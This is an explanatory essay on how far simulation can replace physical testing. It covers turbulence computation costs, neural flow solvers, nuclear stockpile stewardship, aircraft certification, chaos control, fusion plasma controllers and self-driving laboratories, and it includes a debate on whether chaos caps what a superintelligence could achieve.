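Engineers know far more about a new aircraft than biologists know about a cell, because they chose its shape and materials. They still spend years testing prototypes, partly because the turbulent air around the aircraft takes too much computing power to simulate in full, and partly because parts can fail in ways nobody thought to simulate.

### The price of every eddy

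Engineers judge how turbulent a flow will be from its Reynolds number,

Re = *UL*/*ν*

where *U* is the speed of the flow, *L* is the size of the object and *ν* is the fluid's viscosity divided by its density, about 0.000015 square metres per second for air. A 5-metre car moving at 30 metres per second has a Reynolds number of 10 million. When the number is low, friction within the fluid smooths out disturbances. When it is high, they grow into eddies.

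The largest eddies are about as big as the object. They break up into smaller ones and pass on their energy at a rate ε of roughly *U*³/*L* per kilogram, until friction turns it into heat. In 1941 the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov worked out that this happens in eddies of size

*η* ≈ (*ν*³/ε)^(1/4)

Substituting *U*³/*L* for ε gives *L*/*η* ≈ Re^(3/4). A simulation that represents every eddy needs cells about as small as *η* in all three directions, so it needs about Re^(9/4) of them. The time step must shrink in proportion to the cell width, as it does in weather models, so the number of steps grows as Re^(3/4) and the total computation as Re³. *Direct numerical simulation of water-ethanol flows in a T-mixer* (2016) gives the same Re³ rule and describes such simulations as prohibitive at high Reynolds numbers.

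Suppose a simulation at a Reynolds number of 10,000 takes one hour. At 100,000 it needs 178 times as many cells and 5.6 times as many time steps, which is 1,000 times the work, so the same computer would take six weeks. At the car's Reynolds number of 10 million, it would take 114,000 years.

Testing a small model in a wind tunnel doesn't fully avoid the problem. A one-tenth scale car in air moving at the same speed has a tenth of the full-size car's Reynolds number, so its smallest eddies are too large in proportion to the car. Some tunnels compensate by using cold, pressurised gas, because cooling and compressing a gas both reduce its kinematic viscosity, *ν*.

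### Leaving out the small eddies

Most engineers simulate only the average flow, using a method called RANS (Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes). It represents the effect of all the eddies with formulas whose constants come from experiments. Large-eddy simulation computes the big eddies and uses formulas for the small ones. Close to a surface, even the important eddies are tiny, so a version that needs less computation uses formulas there too.

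*Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation* (Yang and Griffin, 2020) estimates how the computation needed to simulate air flowing along a flat plate grows with the Reynolds number (Re). The estimate for full simulation is slightly below Re³ because Yang and Griffin allow larger cells wherever the smallest eddies are larger.

| Method | Work grows as | Effect of a tenfold higher Reynolds number |
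|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Re^2.91 | About 810 times the work |
| Large-eddy simulation | Re^2.72 | About 520 times |
| Large-eddy simulation with formulas near the surface | Re^1.14 | About 14 times |

RANS takes even less computation. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, simulated cars with 22 million cells each, which they consider representative of the best current industrial RANS practice. Simulating one car took 1.8 hours on 256 processor cores. By the Re^(9/4) rule, a full simulation would need about 250 million times as many cells.

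These approximations work well for an airliner in cruise, when air follows the surface of the wing, but they become unreliable when the flow separates. Air speeds up over the top of a wing and then slows down against rising pressure towards the back. Friction has already slowed the layer nearest the surface, and if the wing is tilted steeply, that layer can stop and reverse. The air above it then separates from the wing, and much of the lift disappears.

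Where the flow separates depends on how well eddies mix fast air down to the surface. RANS replaces this mixing with formulas, many of which researchers tuned on flows that stay attached. The near-surface formulas in large-eddy simulation often assume attached flow as well. A small error in the separation point can noticeably change the predicted lift. Designers need that prediction because maximum lift determines how slowly the aircraft can land.

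### Learned flow solvers

A neural network trained on simulations can predict a flow much faster than a conventional solver, but early papers often exaggerated the advantage. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional solver on fluid-related equations, and judged that 60 of them had used a weak comparison. Many had run the conventional solver at a much higher accuracy than the network achieved. In two dimensions, a grid four times as fine takes about 64 times the computation, so this mismatch alone could inflate the reported speedup by a factor of 64. Others had chosen a slow conventional method. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with a better conventional method, which beat the network in seven.

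Later comparisons were stricter. *Numerical PDE solvers outperform neural PDE solvers* (Chatain, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2025) presents a conventional solver that learns only the unknown coefficients in an equation, such as how fast heat spreads at each point. Its squared errors were 10 to 100 times smaller than those of standard neural networks. However, the test equations were simple and did not involve turbulence, and some test data came from a finer version of the same solver, which probably helped it.

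Huang and Stuart's test was more favourable to networks because it did not count the computation used to train them. On a chaotic two-dimensional flow, their network was about ten times faster than a well-chosen conventional solver when errors of around 1 percent were acceptable. It advanced the flow by one unit of time in a single step, while the conventional solver took 128 steps on a 64-by-64 grid. The conventional solver did better when higher accuracy was needed, since a finer grid keeps reducing its error but the network's error levels off. In a separate test on fluid seeping through rock, doubling the training data from 4,000 to 8,000 examples reduced the network's error only from 0.56 to 0.49 percent.

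For cars, the network predicted surface pressure with an average error of 12 to 13.5 percent. A conventional simulation that Huang and Stuart stopped early was about as accurate and took 31 minutes on 256 cores. But the network had learned from 4,000 simulated cars, so a company that had to simulate those cars itself would save nothing until it had evaluated more than 4,000 others. The conventional program was also general-purpose, and *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) warns that comparing such programs with a network specialised for one task can be misleading. Above all, the network's error was measured against a RANS simulation, so its difference from a real car also includes whatever RANS gets wrong.

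A low average error can hide other faults. In *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) started 256 simulations of a chaotic flow from slightly different states and repeated this for 48 cases. Most of the networks they tested got the overall spread between runs about right, but got the spatial patterns of the differences wrong. A conventional simulation on a coarse grid reproduced the patterns much better.

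One network in that study had the smallest error for the first 100 steps but broke down after step 140 in some runs (in the worst case, 50 of 256). The total error of those runs looked normal until step 100, and only comparing each single step with the conventional solver showed that they were going wrong. Some networks also predicted the right number of extreme events overall but assigned them to the wrong starting states. That might not matter for estimating average wear on a wing, but it would matter for predicting which gust could break it.

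Learned solvers are therefore most useful for sorting through thousands of rough designs, with a conventional solver checking the best ones. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) similarly concludes that the right solver depends on how many simulations someone needs and how reliable they must be.

The 2026 proofs that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds don't reduce the computation needed to simulate any flow, because they concern specially constructed flows and provide no shortcut for ordinary ones. In *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac quotes Florian Schaefer of New York University, who points out that engineers already treat the equations as an approximation that holds only under certain conditions.

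### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

Simulation has replaced full tests most completely for American nuclear weapons. The United States has observed a moratorium on nuclear explosive tests since 1992, according to *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026), a report by GAO, the congressional auditors. The 2027 budget request has no line for nuclear testing, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). Every year, the directors of the three weapons laboratories assess whether they need a test, and so far they have concluded that they don't.

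Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, explains the basis for this confidence. Miller formerly directed Lawrence Livermore, one of the three laboratories, and wrote the paper to defend the programme against a critic.

The laboratories began with records of more than 1,000 nuclear explosions. When testing was still allowed, scientists had to calibrate their simulations to individual tests, often with different adjustments for tests of the same family of designs. Miller reports that today's simulations match whole categories of warhead at once, often with little adjustment. This is better evidence that the physics is right than a separate fit to each test. No single approach yet reproduces all the recorded tests.

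Records of failures are especially valuable. In 1999, a simulation that took a whole supercomputer 20 days showed why a test had failed more than 20 years earlier.

Computing power grew about ten-million-fold in thirty years, but faster computers alone could not explain why simulations of past nuclear tests had, since the 1960s, seemed to show energy going missing. That took new theory and new experiments as well as better simulations. The laboratories now compress plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and use giant lasers to recreate the temperatures and pressures of a nuclear explosion. The government has planned 46 investments in research facilities over 20 years, according to GAO. Smaller tests can also be slow. Newswise reports that blast tests used to check models of how a weapon withstands a shock last milliseconds but take months to plan.

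The laboratories also avoided new designs. Miller compares the weapons refurbished so far to a restored 1980s Chevrolet, and says the laboratories are only now starting to consider designs that differ in some details from tested ones. Miller considers the approach valid as long as changes stay close to the archive and the weapons have enough margin, meaning they would still work if conditions were somewhat worse than expected.

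The critic, defence analyst Mark Schneider, likens the programme to putting aircraft into service without ever flying them. Miller replies that nuclear tests never established reliability on their own, because there were too few of them and the tested devices usually differed from the weapons in service. This is a good answer to the claim that tests used to provide certainty, but it doesn't show that the simulations are right about ageing weapons. Outsiders can't easily judge whether they are, because most of the evidence is classified.

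### Aircraft that still have to fly

Aircraft makers also have good simulations and decades of test records, yet they still build and fly prototypes. Airbus flew five A350 test aircraft for more than 2,600 hours over 15 months before European regulators certified the model in 2014. Duraisamy cites thousands of hours of physical tests as one reason AI might speed up aviation only about 1.4-fold.

Justin Beroz, who runs an engineering company specialising in turbulence, told Kovac that a new airliner can take a decade and cost $30 billion, with roughly half the time and money going on physical prototypes. He blames poor flow software, but that is probably only part of the explanation, because Miller notes that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time. If so, much of the testing must serve other purposes, such as proving that the structure is strong enough and the systems work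 together.

An aircraft wing, for example, must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, and hold it for three seconds. When Airbus bent the wings of an A380 in 2006, one broke at about 1.45 times the greatest expected load. A 3 percent shortfall is small for such a complicated structure, but Airbus still had to reinforce the wing. A bridge designer could cover an error of that size by using more steel, but every extra kilogram on an aircraft makes it burn more fuel for decades. Aircraft designers therefore keep their margins thin, which requires more accurate predictions.

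Wear takes longer to test. From 2010 to 2015, Boeing used machines to push and pull on a 787 airframe through 165,000 simulated flights, nearly four times the aircraft's design life. The test delayed the aircraft by much less than five years, because US rules let airlines fly a new model before its test ends, as long as no aircraft in service has made more than half as many flights as the test airframe has simulated. Airlines began flying the 787 in 2011.

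### A rocket that hit itself

SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, failed on its first three launches, between 2006 and 2008. On the third, the lower stage separated as planned, then caught up with the upper stage and hit it because its new engine kept producing a little thrust after shutting down. SpaceX had tested the engine on the ground, but the air pressure there was higher than the pressure left in the engine, which hid the effect. The stages separated high above the ground, where there was almost no air pressure.

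The engineers fixed the problem by adding a slightly longer delay before the stages separated, and the next launch reached orbit eight weeks later. A simple simulation would have predicted the collision if someone had entered the right value for the leftover thrust. The failure came from missing information, as with the old water pipe, and not from chaos or the amount of computing required. But this time the engineers didn't know the information was missing.

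### When simulation can replace a test

The nuclear laboratories can rely on simulation largely because they stay close to designs already tested in nuclear explosions. Falcon 1's new engine was outside SpaceX's experience. But engineers can easily overestimate how close a new design is to an old one. Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner that had flown for decades. Its larger engines sat further forward and changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. Faulty readings from a single sensor triggered that software on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

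How much engineers must test before use also depends on the consequences of failure. SpaceX could risk losing rockets that carried no people, and its engineers learned from each launch. Airlines can't learn by losing planes with passengers aboard, so manufacturers do far more testing before the first passenger boards. For nuclear weapons, a US explosive test could lead other countries to resume testing, which is a reason to accept indirect evidence even though the consequences of being wrong are serious.

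Neither prototypes nor simulations alone are enough for very rare failures. Regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this with 95 percent confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for rare side effects in drug trials. The A350's 2,600 hours of flight tests could rule out only rates above about one in 870 hours.

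Engineers test parts separately and calculate how often they would fail together. Suppose an aircraft can fly with either of its two hydraulic pumps, and each pump fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours, well within the regulatory limit of once in a billion. But if just 1 percent of failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as contaminated fluid, the aircraft loses both about once in 10 million hours, 100 times as often as the rules allow.

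The accuracy of the calculation depends on how complete the list of causes is. Engineers already know most of the ways that parts with a long service record fail, which is another reason they can change a familiar design with less testing. AI systems could search for overlooked causes much faster than people by reading accident reports and simulating combinations of faults. Flying a prototype can reveal causes missing from the list, but a test programme of 2,600 hours would almost certainly miss one that occurs once in 10 million hours.

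## Does a limit on prediction limit what can be invented?

Engineers build reliable aircraft even though nobody can predict the individual eddies around a wing. This counts against a well-known argument about superintelligent AI, that chaos limits what anyone can do because it limits what anyone can predict.

### The argument for a low ceiling

Heninger and Johnson question the assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform people at almost everything. By superintelligence they mean something with unlimited thinking power that still has to obey the laws of physics. Their argument has three steps:

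1. To do many tasks very well, you have to predict what will happen under each of your choices.
2. Nobody, however intelligent, can make such predictions beyond a chaotic system's predictability horizon.
3. Tasks that depend on those predictions therefore have a low ceiling, meaning that even a superintelligence can't be very good at them.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses three games to show how the room for improvement on human skill varies. Tic-tac-toe is so simple that most people learn as children to force a draw, so a superintelligence could hardly improve on them. Chess had plenty of room for improvement, and computers have beaten the best players since 1997. Pinball has little room because it is so unpredictable that nobody can tell where the ball will be after about a dozen bounces.

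Heninger and Johnson still expect that many tasks can be done much better than humans can do them, and they think a superintelligence might find statistical patterns in chaos that people have missed. AI Impacts also rejects a stronger claim by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who argued that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, so people assisted by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. Barak and Edelman's evidence included Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers had higher cognitive abilities than mayors and chief executives. AI Impacts replies that intelligence still helps under chaos, partly because good rules of thumb are hard to find, but each further increase in intelligence helps less.

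### Plans that avoid the unpredictable

Critics mostly accept the second step and dispute the first. Their best evidence is Heninger's own description of professional pinball. Professionals catch the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, instead of trying to predict a dozen bounces. The limit on predicting bounces still exists, but it doesn't cap the score because a good player can keep the ball away from the discs.

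Inventors can likewise choose methods that don't depend on predicting a chaotic system. Someone who wants to send a message across the Atlantic can lay a cable instead of trying to predict where the currents will carry a bottle.

Critics also say that the argument applies to people, who have invented vaccines and aircraft in the same chaotic world. To show that chaos would stop a more intelligent inventor, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the useful regularities in nature, and nobody has. This is a good answer to the claim that chaos rules out superhuman invention in general, but Heninger and Johnson claim only that it caps performance on some tasks.

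AI could also have a large overall advantage over people even if it can improve little on their performance in some tasks. A million copies of a first-rate engineer, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, might be no better than today's forecasters at predicting a storm two months ahead, but they could still design far more machines than today's engineers.

Finally, an agent that can act repeatedly doesn't need a long forecast. If a pinball player could reach under the glass, they could guide the ball between the discs for hours while predicting its path only a fraction of a second ahead. Defenders of the ceiling can correctly reply that this works only while the player keeps guiding the ball, and only if they can see it and move fast enough. Control theory makes both conditions precise.

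### Controlling chaos with small nudges

A chaotic system contains infinitely many repeating patterns of motion, called unstable periodic orbits. A system exactly on one of these orbits would stay there, but the slightest error makes it drift away, like a pencil falling from its tip. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, worked out how to hold a system near one of these orbits. Once the system happens to pass close to the chosen orbit, a controller keeps it there with small changes to one adjustable setting.

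Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, explain the method with the calculation that repeatedly replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*), except that an adjustable number *r* takes the place of the 4:

*rx*(1 − *x*)

When *r* is 3.8, the results are still chaotic. The simplest orbit is the balance point *p* = 1 − 1/*r*, or about 0.7368, which the calculation turns into itself. Any small deviation from *p* grows 1.8-fold at each step and switches sides. The controller can cancel it by changing *r* for one step by

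Δ*r* = *r*(2*p* − 1)(*x* − *p*)/[*p*(1 − *p*)] ≈ 9.28(*x* − *p*)

Suppose *x* is 0.7468, which is 0.01 above the balance point. Without a change to *r*, it would become 0.7185 at the next step, which is 0.018 too low. The formula raises *r* by 0.093, and *x* becomes 0.7360, less than 0.001 too low. The next adjustment to *r* is only −0.008, and it brings *x* within 0.00001 of the balance point.

Real measurements contain errors. If each measurement of *x* is off by 0.0001, a forecast that starts near the balance point will be off by about 0.1 after 12 steps. A controller with the same measurement error can keep *x* within about 0.0002 of the balance point indefinitely, because it measures again at every step and the error grows only 1.8-fold between measurements.

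The same reasoning gives a rough rule for other systems. If λ is the Lyapunov exponent, δ the measurement error, τ the time needed to measure and correct, and *c* the largest deviation the controller can undo, control is possible when

δ e^(λτ) < *c*

This is the horizon formula with the time between corrections in place of the forecast length, so more frequent corrections can make up for poor measurements or weak nudges.

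The controller has to wait until the system comes close enough to the orbit to control, and in this example, halving the largest permitted nudge doubles the average wait. Random noise can also knock the system away from the orbit, and the controller then has to wait for it to return. If the system changes as fast as the equipment can react, the controller has to calculate its nudges further ahead. In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) derived formulas for doing this one or more cycles in advance, which requires a slightly longer forecast.

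Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be useful, because small nudges can switch a chaotic machine between many different patterns of motion, whereas a machine with one stable pattern would need a major redesign to do anything else. According to Boccaletti and colleagues, experimenters had controlled chaos in a magnetically driven metal ribbon, electronic circuits, lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue by 2000. Controlling patterns spread over a large space, as in turbulence, was still an open problem.

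### Holding a fusion plasma in place

Fusion reactors depend on fast control. One type, the tokamak, uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of extremely hot, electrically charged gas called a plasma. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it hold its heat but makes it unstable, so any drift up or down grows exponentially. This drift isn't technically chaotic, but as in a chaotic system, the controller has to correct the error before it grows too large.

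Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* that 38 percent of 251 runs on this Chinese machine ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical drift caused 77 percent of these disruptions. The team trained a neural network in a simulation reconstructed from an earlier run, then used it to control the plasma's vertical position in more than ten real runs. In the seven they analysed closely, the average error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres. The machine's usual controller was about as accurate but used more effort from the control coil.

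The usual controller follows a simple formula based on the current error, how fast it is changing and how much has accumulated. Such controllers remain standard on many tokamaks, so intelligence has not been the main requirement for keeping a plasma in place. Simple feedback can also compensate for a wrong model. In the team's simulations, a controller designed from a simplified model of one run left the plasma persistently off target in another. Adding a term for accumulated error brought the plasma within 5 millimetres of the target in 79 milliseconds.

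Better prediction helps by giving earlier warning. *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) reports that Princeton researchers tested their AI system PACMAN in five experiments on a real fusion machine, with people setting the goals. PACMAN made a decision every 20 milliseconds (Kowal, 2026, *Sztuczna inteligencja przejęła kontrolę nad plazmą. Ludzkość może spać spokojnie*). In one experiment, it detected signs of a dangerous instability about 200 milliseconds ahead and adjusted the plasma to prevent it. That warning was enough because it left time for about ten decisions.

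*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used learned controllers to adjust the magnetic fields of at least five tokamaks. The paper's own controller, which has so far run only in simulation, has the harder task of taking a small new plasma to its full current and final shape. Across 1,024 test scenarios, the plasma reached the intended type of shape in 86 percent of cases and kept it until the end of the 1.2-second run in 58 percent. It kept the shape to the end in more than 70 percent of cases with targets below 300 kiloamperes, but in only 28 percent of those with higher targets. Adishchev and colleagues believe that the machine couldn't reach many of the failed targets without extra heating, in which case a more intelligent controller wouldn't reach them either.

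These controllers manage a few large-scale quantities, such as the plasma's position, shape and current, but do not control small-scale turbulence. They also depend on real machines for their data. *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* (Antipov, 2026) reported in October that Nvidia and Google DeepMind were working on a simulation of the SPARC tokamak, called a digital twin, that will learn from every pulse of the real machine.

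### Designing the chaos out

Changing a system is often easier than continually correcting it. In the calculation above, lowering *r* from 3.8 to 2 removes the chaos completely. A starting value of 0.6 becomes 0.48, then 0.4992, then 0.499999, and every other starting value between 0 and 1 also approaches 0.5. Boccaletti and colleagues set this solution aside as uninteresting, and Ott and colleagues note that such a large change may be expensive. It may cost very little if an engineer is still designing the system.

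Damping is one way to stabilise a system without predicting what will disturb it. A car's shock absorbers turn the energy of a bump into heat, so the car stops bouncing before the next bump. Built-in feedback can also stabilise a system, as when a thermostat corrects a room's temperature without anyone predicting the weather. Some systems can be stabilised without measurements. For example, a pendulum will balance upside down if a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough.

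Safety margins reduce the need for exact predictions. If a bridge is strong enough for the worst gust, engineers don't need to predict when that gust will come. Modular parts can also stop errors from passing along a chain. For example, a computer's logic gates remove small errors instead of enlarging them as pinball bounces do. Suppose 0 volts stands for 0 and 1 volt for 1, and each gate produces a clean output if its input is within 0.3 volts of the right value. The next gate then removes an error of 0.1 volts, which is why a computer can perform billions of steps in a row and get the same answer each time.

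Traffic is a less clear example. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes evidence that traffic can be chaotic, and says that engineers try to design roads that keep it flowing smoothly.

More predictable designs sometimes perform worse. A rounder plasma would be easier to hold in place but would lose heat faster, so fusion engineers accept a less stable shape and build a faster controller to hold it.

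### Where neither approach works well

People didn't design the atmosphere and can't correct it everywhere at once. AI Impacts calls the weather partly controllable, for example by seeding clouds, but only if people adjust their interventions every day. Those interventions might need enormous amounts of energy. Warming all the air above a square 1,000 kilometres wide by one degree takes about 10¹⁹ joules, roughly six days of the world's energy use. A smaller push could be made earlier, because chaos would amplify it. But if disturbances in large weather systems double every three days, a push made ten days ahead could be only about ten times smaller, and someone would have to predict its effects over those ten days. Releasing energy already stored in clouds might take less effort, but it would still require knowing where the storm would go.

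The main obstacle with the climate is delay. Long-term averages may be predictable, and people can change them, but the full effects of an intervention take decades to appear. Researchers also have no second Earth on which to test an intervention first.

Epidemics respond faster, though often not fast enough for smooth control. If cases double every three days and a new restriction takes ten days to affect the reported numbers, cases grow tenfold before anyone can see whether it worked. The start of an outbreak depends heavily on chance, because an infected traveller may infect nobody or twenty people. Damping can still help if it is ready beforehand. When vaccines and ventilation reduce the average number of people each patient infects to 0.8, 100 cases lead to only about 400 more, regardless of who the patients are.

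Ecosystems are hard to measure and adjust, and sometimes impossible to restore. The flour-beetle experiments worked because biologists could count the beetles and adjust their numbers, but a lake contains far too many species for that. In 1935, Australian scientists released cane toads to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles but spread across much of northern Australia, and nobody has found a way to remove them.

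Releasing the toads was also a one-off decision. Feedback can't help when there is no chance to act again, so the original plan has to be good enough. Planners can add margins or try a small version first, but a small trial may miss effects that appear only at full scale.

### Which research has a ceiling

Chaos does little to limit most invention. It doesn't limit mathematics or most software, and it isn't the main obstacle in chemistry or cell biology. A drug or an engine also has to work in much the same way each time, so inventors already concentrate on systems whose useful properties are repeatable.

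Limits on prediction do constrain research that aims to forecast particular events in a chaotic system, such as which day a storm will arrive next season. They also constrain projects that try to steer an open system with a few early interventions.

People disagree about whether limits on prediction would prevent us from copying a brain. AI Impacts estimates that errors in the activity of connected neurons typically grow substantially within a second, so even an excellent copy would soon diverge from the original. Heninger and Johnson think this could make brain emulation on ordinary computers far harder or impossible. Critics reply that a copy could think in the same way without having the same thoughts at the same moments, and that a random number generator could replace any useful noise. That would work if the statistics of the brain's activity are stable, but nobody knows whether they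 are.

Inventions that have to work inside or alongside a chaotic process, such as fusion reactors, fall between these cases. Their designers need reliable statistics, quick sensors, strong enough controls and time on a real machine. The method of Ott and colleagues doesn't require equations for the system, but someone must first record how the system moves and how it responds to a nudge.

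## How much faster can the experiments themselves become?

Researchers can save time in the laboratory by running fewer experiments, running more of them in parallel, making each one shorter, or waiting less between them. Robots mainly help by running experiments in parallel and reducing the wait between them, while better algorithms reduce the number of experiments needed. Shortening each experiment is often hardest, because its length depends on how quickly the material changes or the patient responds.

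### When parallel work saves time

Suppose that an engineer is developing a rustproof paint. Each test exposes samples to salt spray for two weeks, and the engineer then needs a week to study the results and mix the next paints. If the work takes *R* rounds, each with a latency *L* followed by a wait *w*, the total time is

*T* = *R*(*L* + *w*)

Five rounds, each with a two-week test and a week of waiting, take 5 × (2 + 1) = 15 weeks. Testing a thousand paints per round instead of ten doesn't shorten this if the engineer still needs five rounds and each depends on the one before. A robot that eliminated the week of waiting would cut the total to 10 weeks, and so would a one-week test.

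Parallel tests save time when they reduce the number of rounds. Suppose the engineer wants to know the highest temperature a glue can survive, and has divided the plausible range into 1,024 small steps. One test in the middle of the range rules out half the steps, so ten tests in a row find the answer. Three evenly spaced tests run in parallel rule out three quarters of the steps in one round.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Time at two weeks per round |
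|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 weeks |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 10 weeks |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 4 weeks |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 | 2 weeks |

Finishing ten times sooner takes about a hundred times as many tests. This speedup is possible only because the engineer can list every test in advance. A chemist studying impurities can't do that, because they have to find out which impurity forms before they can check whether it is toxic.

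### How an algorithm chooses the next experiment

In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out the experiments and an algorithm chooses each one from the results so far. King traces the design to Eve, a drug-screening robot built after Adam. The usual algorithm, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the results. For every untested recipe, the model predicts a result μ with an uncertainty σ, which is small near recipes already tried and large far from them.

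The algorithm then needs a rule for choosing. A common one, expected improvement, averages how far a recipe might exceed the best result so far, *y*₀, and counts any shortfall as zero:

EI = (μ − *y*₀)Φ(*z*) + σφ(*z*), with *z* = (μ − *y*₀)/σ

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(*z*) is the area under it to the left of *z*. Suppose the best yield so far is 70 percent. The model predicts a yield of 71 percent for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 68 percent for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 6 points. A's expected improvement is 1.1 points and B's is 1.5, so the algorithm tries B. B will probably yield less than the current best, but it is more likely than A to beat it by a wide margin.

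In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a robot mix food colouring and water to match a target colour. Bayesian optimisation began with 12 random mixtures and then chose 36 more, one at a time. All 48 took about four hours, or five minutes each, without human intervention. Bayesian optimisation matched two of the three targets, after 21 and 34 mixtures. An agent running Claude Opus 5 matched all three, after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures, without being told that the task involved colour. Part of the agent's advantage may come from starting with five planned mixtures instead of 12 random ones, and with only one run per target, chance could have strongly affected the results.

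### The acceleration factor

Researchers measure the savings with the acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach some target divided by the number the algorithm needs:

AF = *n*(reference)/*n*(algorithm)

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 63 benchmarks from 42 studies. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Only seven of the 33 factors listed individually came from running both the self-driving lab's method and the comparison method in a real laboratory. The others came from replaying recorded data or from computer models.

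The reference method was usually random sampling. Random sampling needs 69 experiments for an even chance of finding one of the best 1 percent of recipes, so a factor of 6 would reduce that to about 12. This saves materials and robot time, but it may not shorten the search. The 69 random experiments don't depend on each other, so a large enough laboratory could run them all at once. If each experiment takes two weeks, the random search would then finish in two weeks, while an algorithm that chooses its 12 experiments one at a time would need 24. In practice, laboratories compromise by letting the algorithm choose a batch at a time.

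The factors tended to be larger for recipes with more variables, where random sampling does especially badly. If good recipes occupy a tenth of each variable's range, a random guess succeeds once in 100 attempts with two variables and once in 10,000 with four. No chemist would search that way, so a large factor partly reflects a weak baseline.

Few studies compared Bayesian optimisation with skilled experimenters. In one that Adesiji and colleagues describe, 50 expert chemists competed with the algorithm to raise the yield of a reaction with ten variables. After five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15 percent higher. The algorithm was ahead on average by the fifteenth experiment, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. When synthesis temperature was the only variable, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten.

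### A propylene catalyst in five rounds

Kim, Mahesh and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated discovery of CO2-to-C3-hydrocarbon electrocatalysts with human-in-the-loop*, looked for a catalyst that uses electricity to turn carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. Each catalyst could contain up to three of 15 metals. They began with the 15 pure metals and all 105 equal two-metal mixtures, then ran five rounds of 30 catalysts each. After every round, a model predicted which catalysts would do well, and the chemists corrected it by hand where its reasoning looked wrong. The fifth round produced the best catalyst, copper with 2 percent indium.

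The robot made 60 catalysts in about 28 hours, and ten test cells running in parallel tested 30 catalysts in 2.1 hours. Each catalyst gave three gas samples, and the analyser needed 14 minutes per sample, so analysing all 90 samples took 21 hours.

According to *The convergent laboratory* (Huerta, Wang and colleagues, 2026), this approach cut the search from an estimated 60 weeks to 5. In their main text, Kim and colleagues put the conventional search at about 34 weeks. They simulated that search rather than running it, using a model trained on their own measurements. The simulated laboratory tested 12 catalysts a week, chosen by Bayesian optimisation, until it found a good one. Depending on the estimate, the new approach therefore took about a seventh or a twelfth as many weeks. The gain may be smaller, because five weeks for five rounds probably leaves out the 120 starting catalysts.

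Northwestern University's Trienens Institute gives a larger figure in *Advancing how scientists use AI to accelerate energy science discovery*, calling the discovery about 165 times faster than conventional screening. That figure is a ratio of two composite scores, which count human labour as well as speed, so it does not mean the discovery took 1/165 of the time.

### Robotic laboratories in 2026

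Most self-driving laboratories have done one kind of task with a few instruments, but the newest ones are broader. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through over 11,000 steps of biology experiments, according to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). Huerta and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon University's shared robotic laboratory has more than 80 major instruments and mobile robots that carry samples between them. In December, Amazon committed up to $100 million to materials research that uses Lila Sciences' robotic laboratories, according to Newsroom America.

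Counts of steps and instruments don't show how much sooner a result arrived. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that Gemini 4 and the company's robotic laboratory conceived and validated a new chemical reaction in 31 days, but there is no estimate of how long chemists would have taken. The time a reaction takes still limits how fast such a laboratory can work. Another reaction that the laboratory studied, with OpenAI, runs for 18 hours, which allows at most nine rounds a week however many samples the robots prepare.

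Robots also break down and misread results. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories that run around the clock but still need people to repair them. Google's AI agent for laboratory work once concluded that it had found a better protein (张, 2026, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*), but a control experiment showed that the protein didn't recognise its target at all. The agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Skipping the control would have been quicker, but later rounds would have built on a false result. The dispute over A-Lab's "new" compounds began similarly, with a robotic laboratory that produced samples faster than its software could reliably identify them.

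### Faster substitutes for slow tests

Kim and colleagues ran their winning catalyst for 30 hours, but practical use requires it to last more than 500 hours, or about three weeks. If durability had guided their search, five rounds would have taken at least 15 weeks, no matter how many test cells they used.

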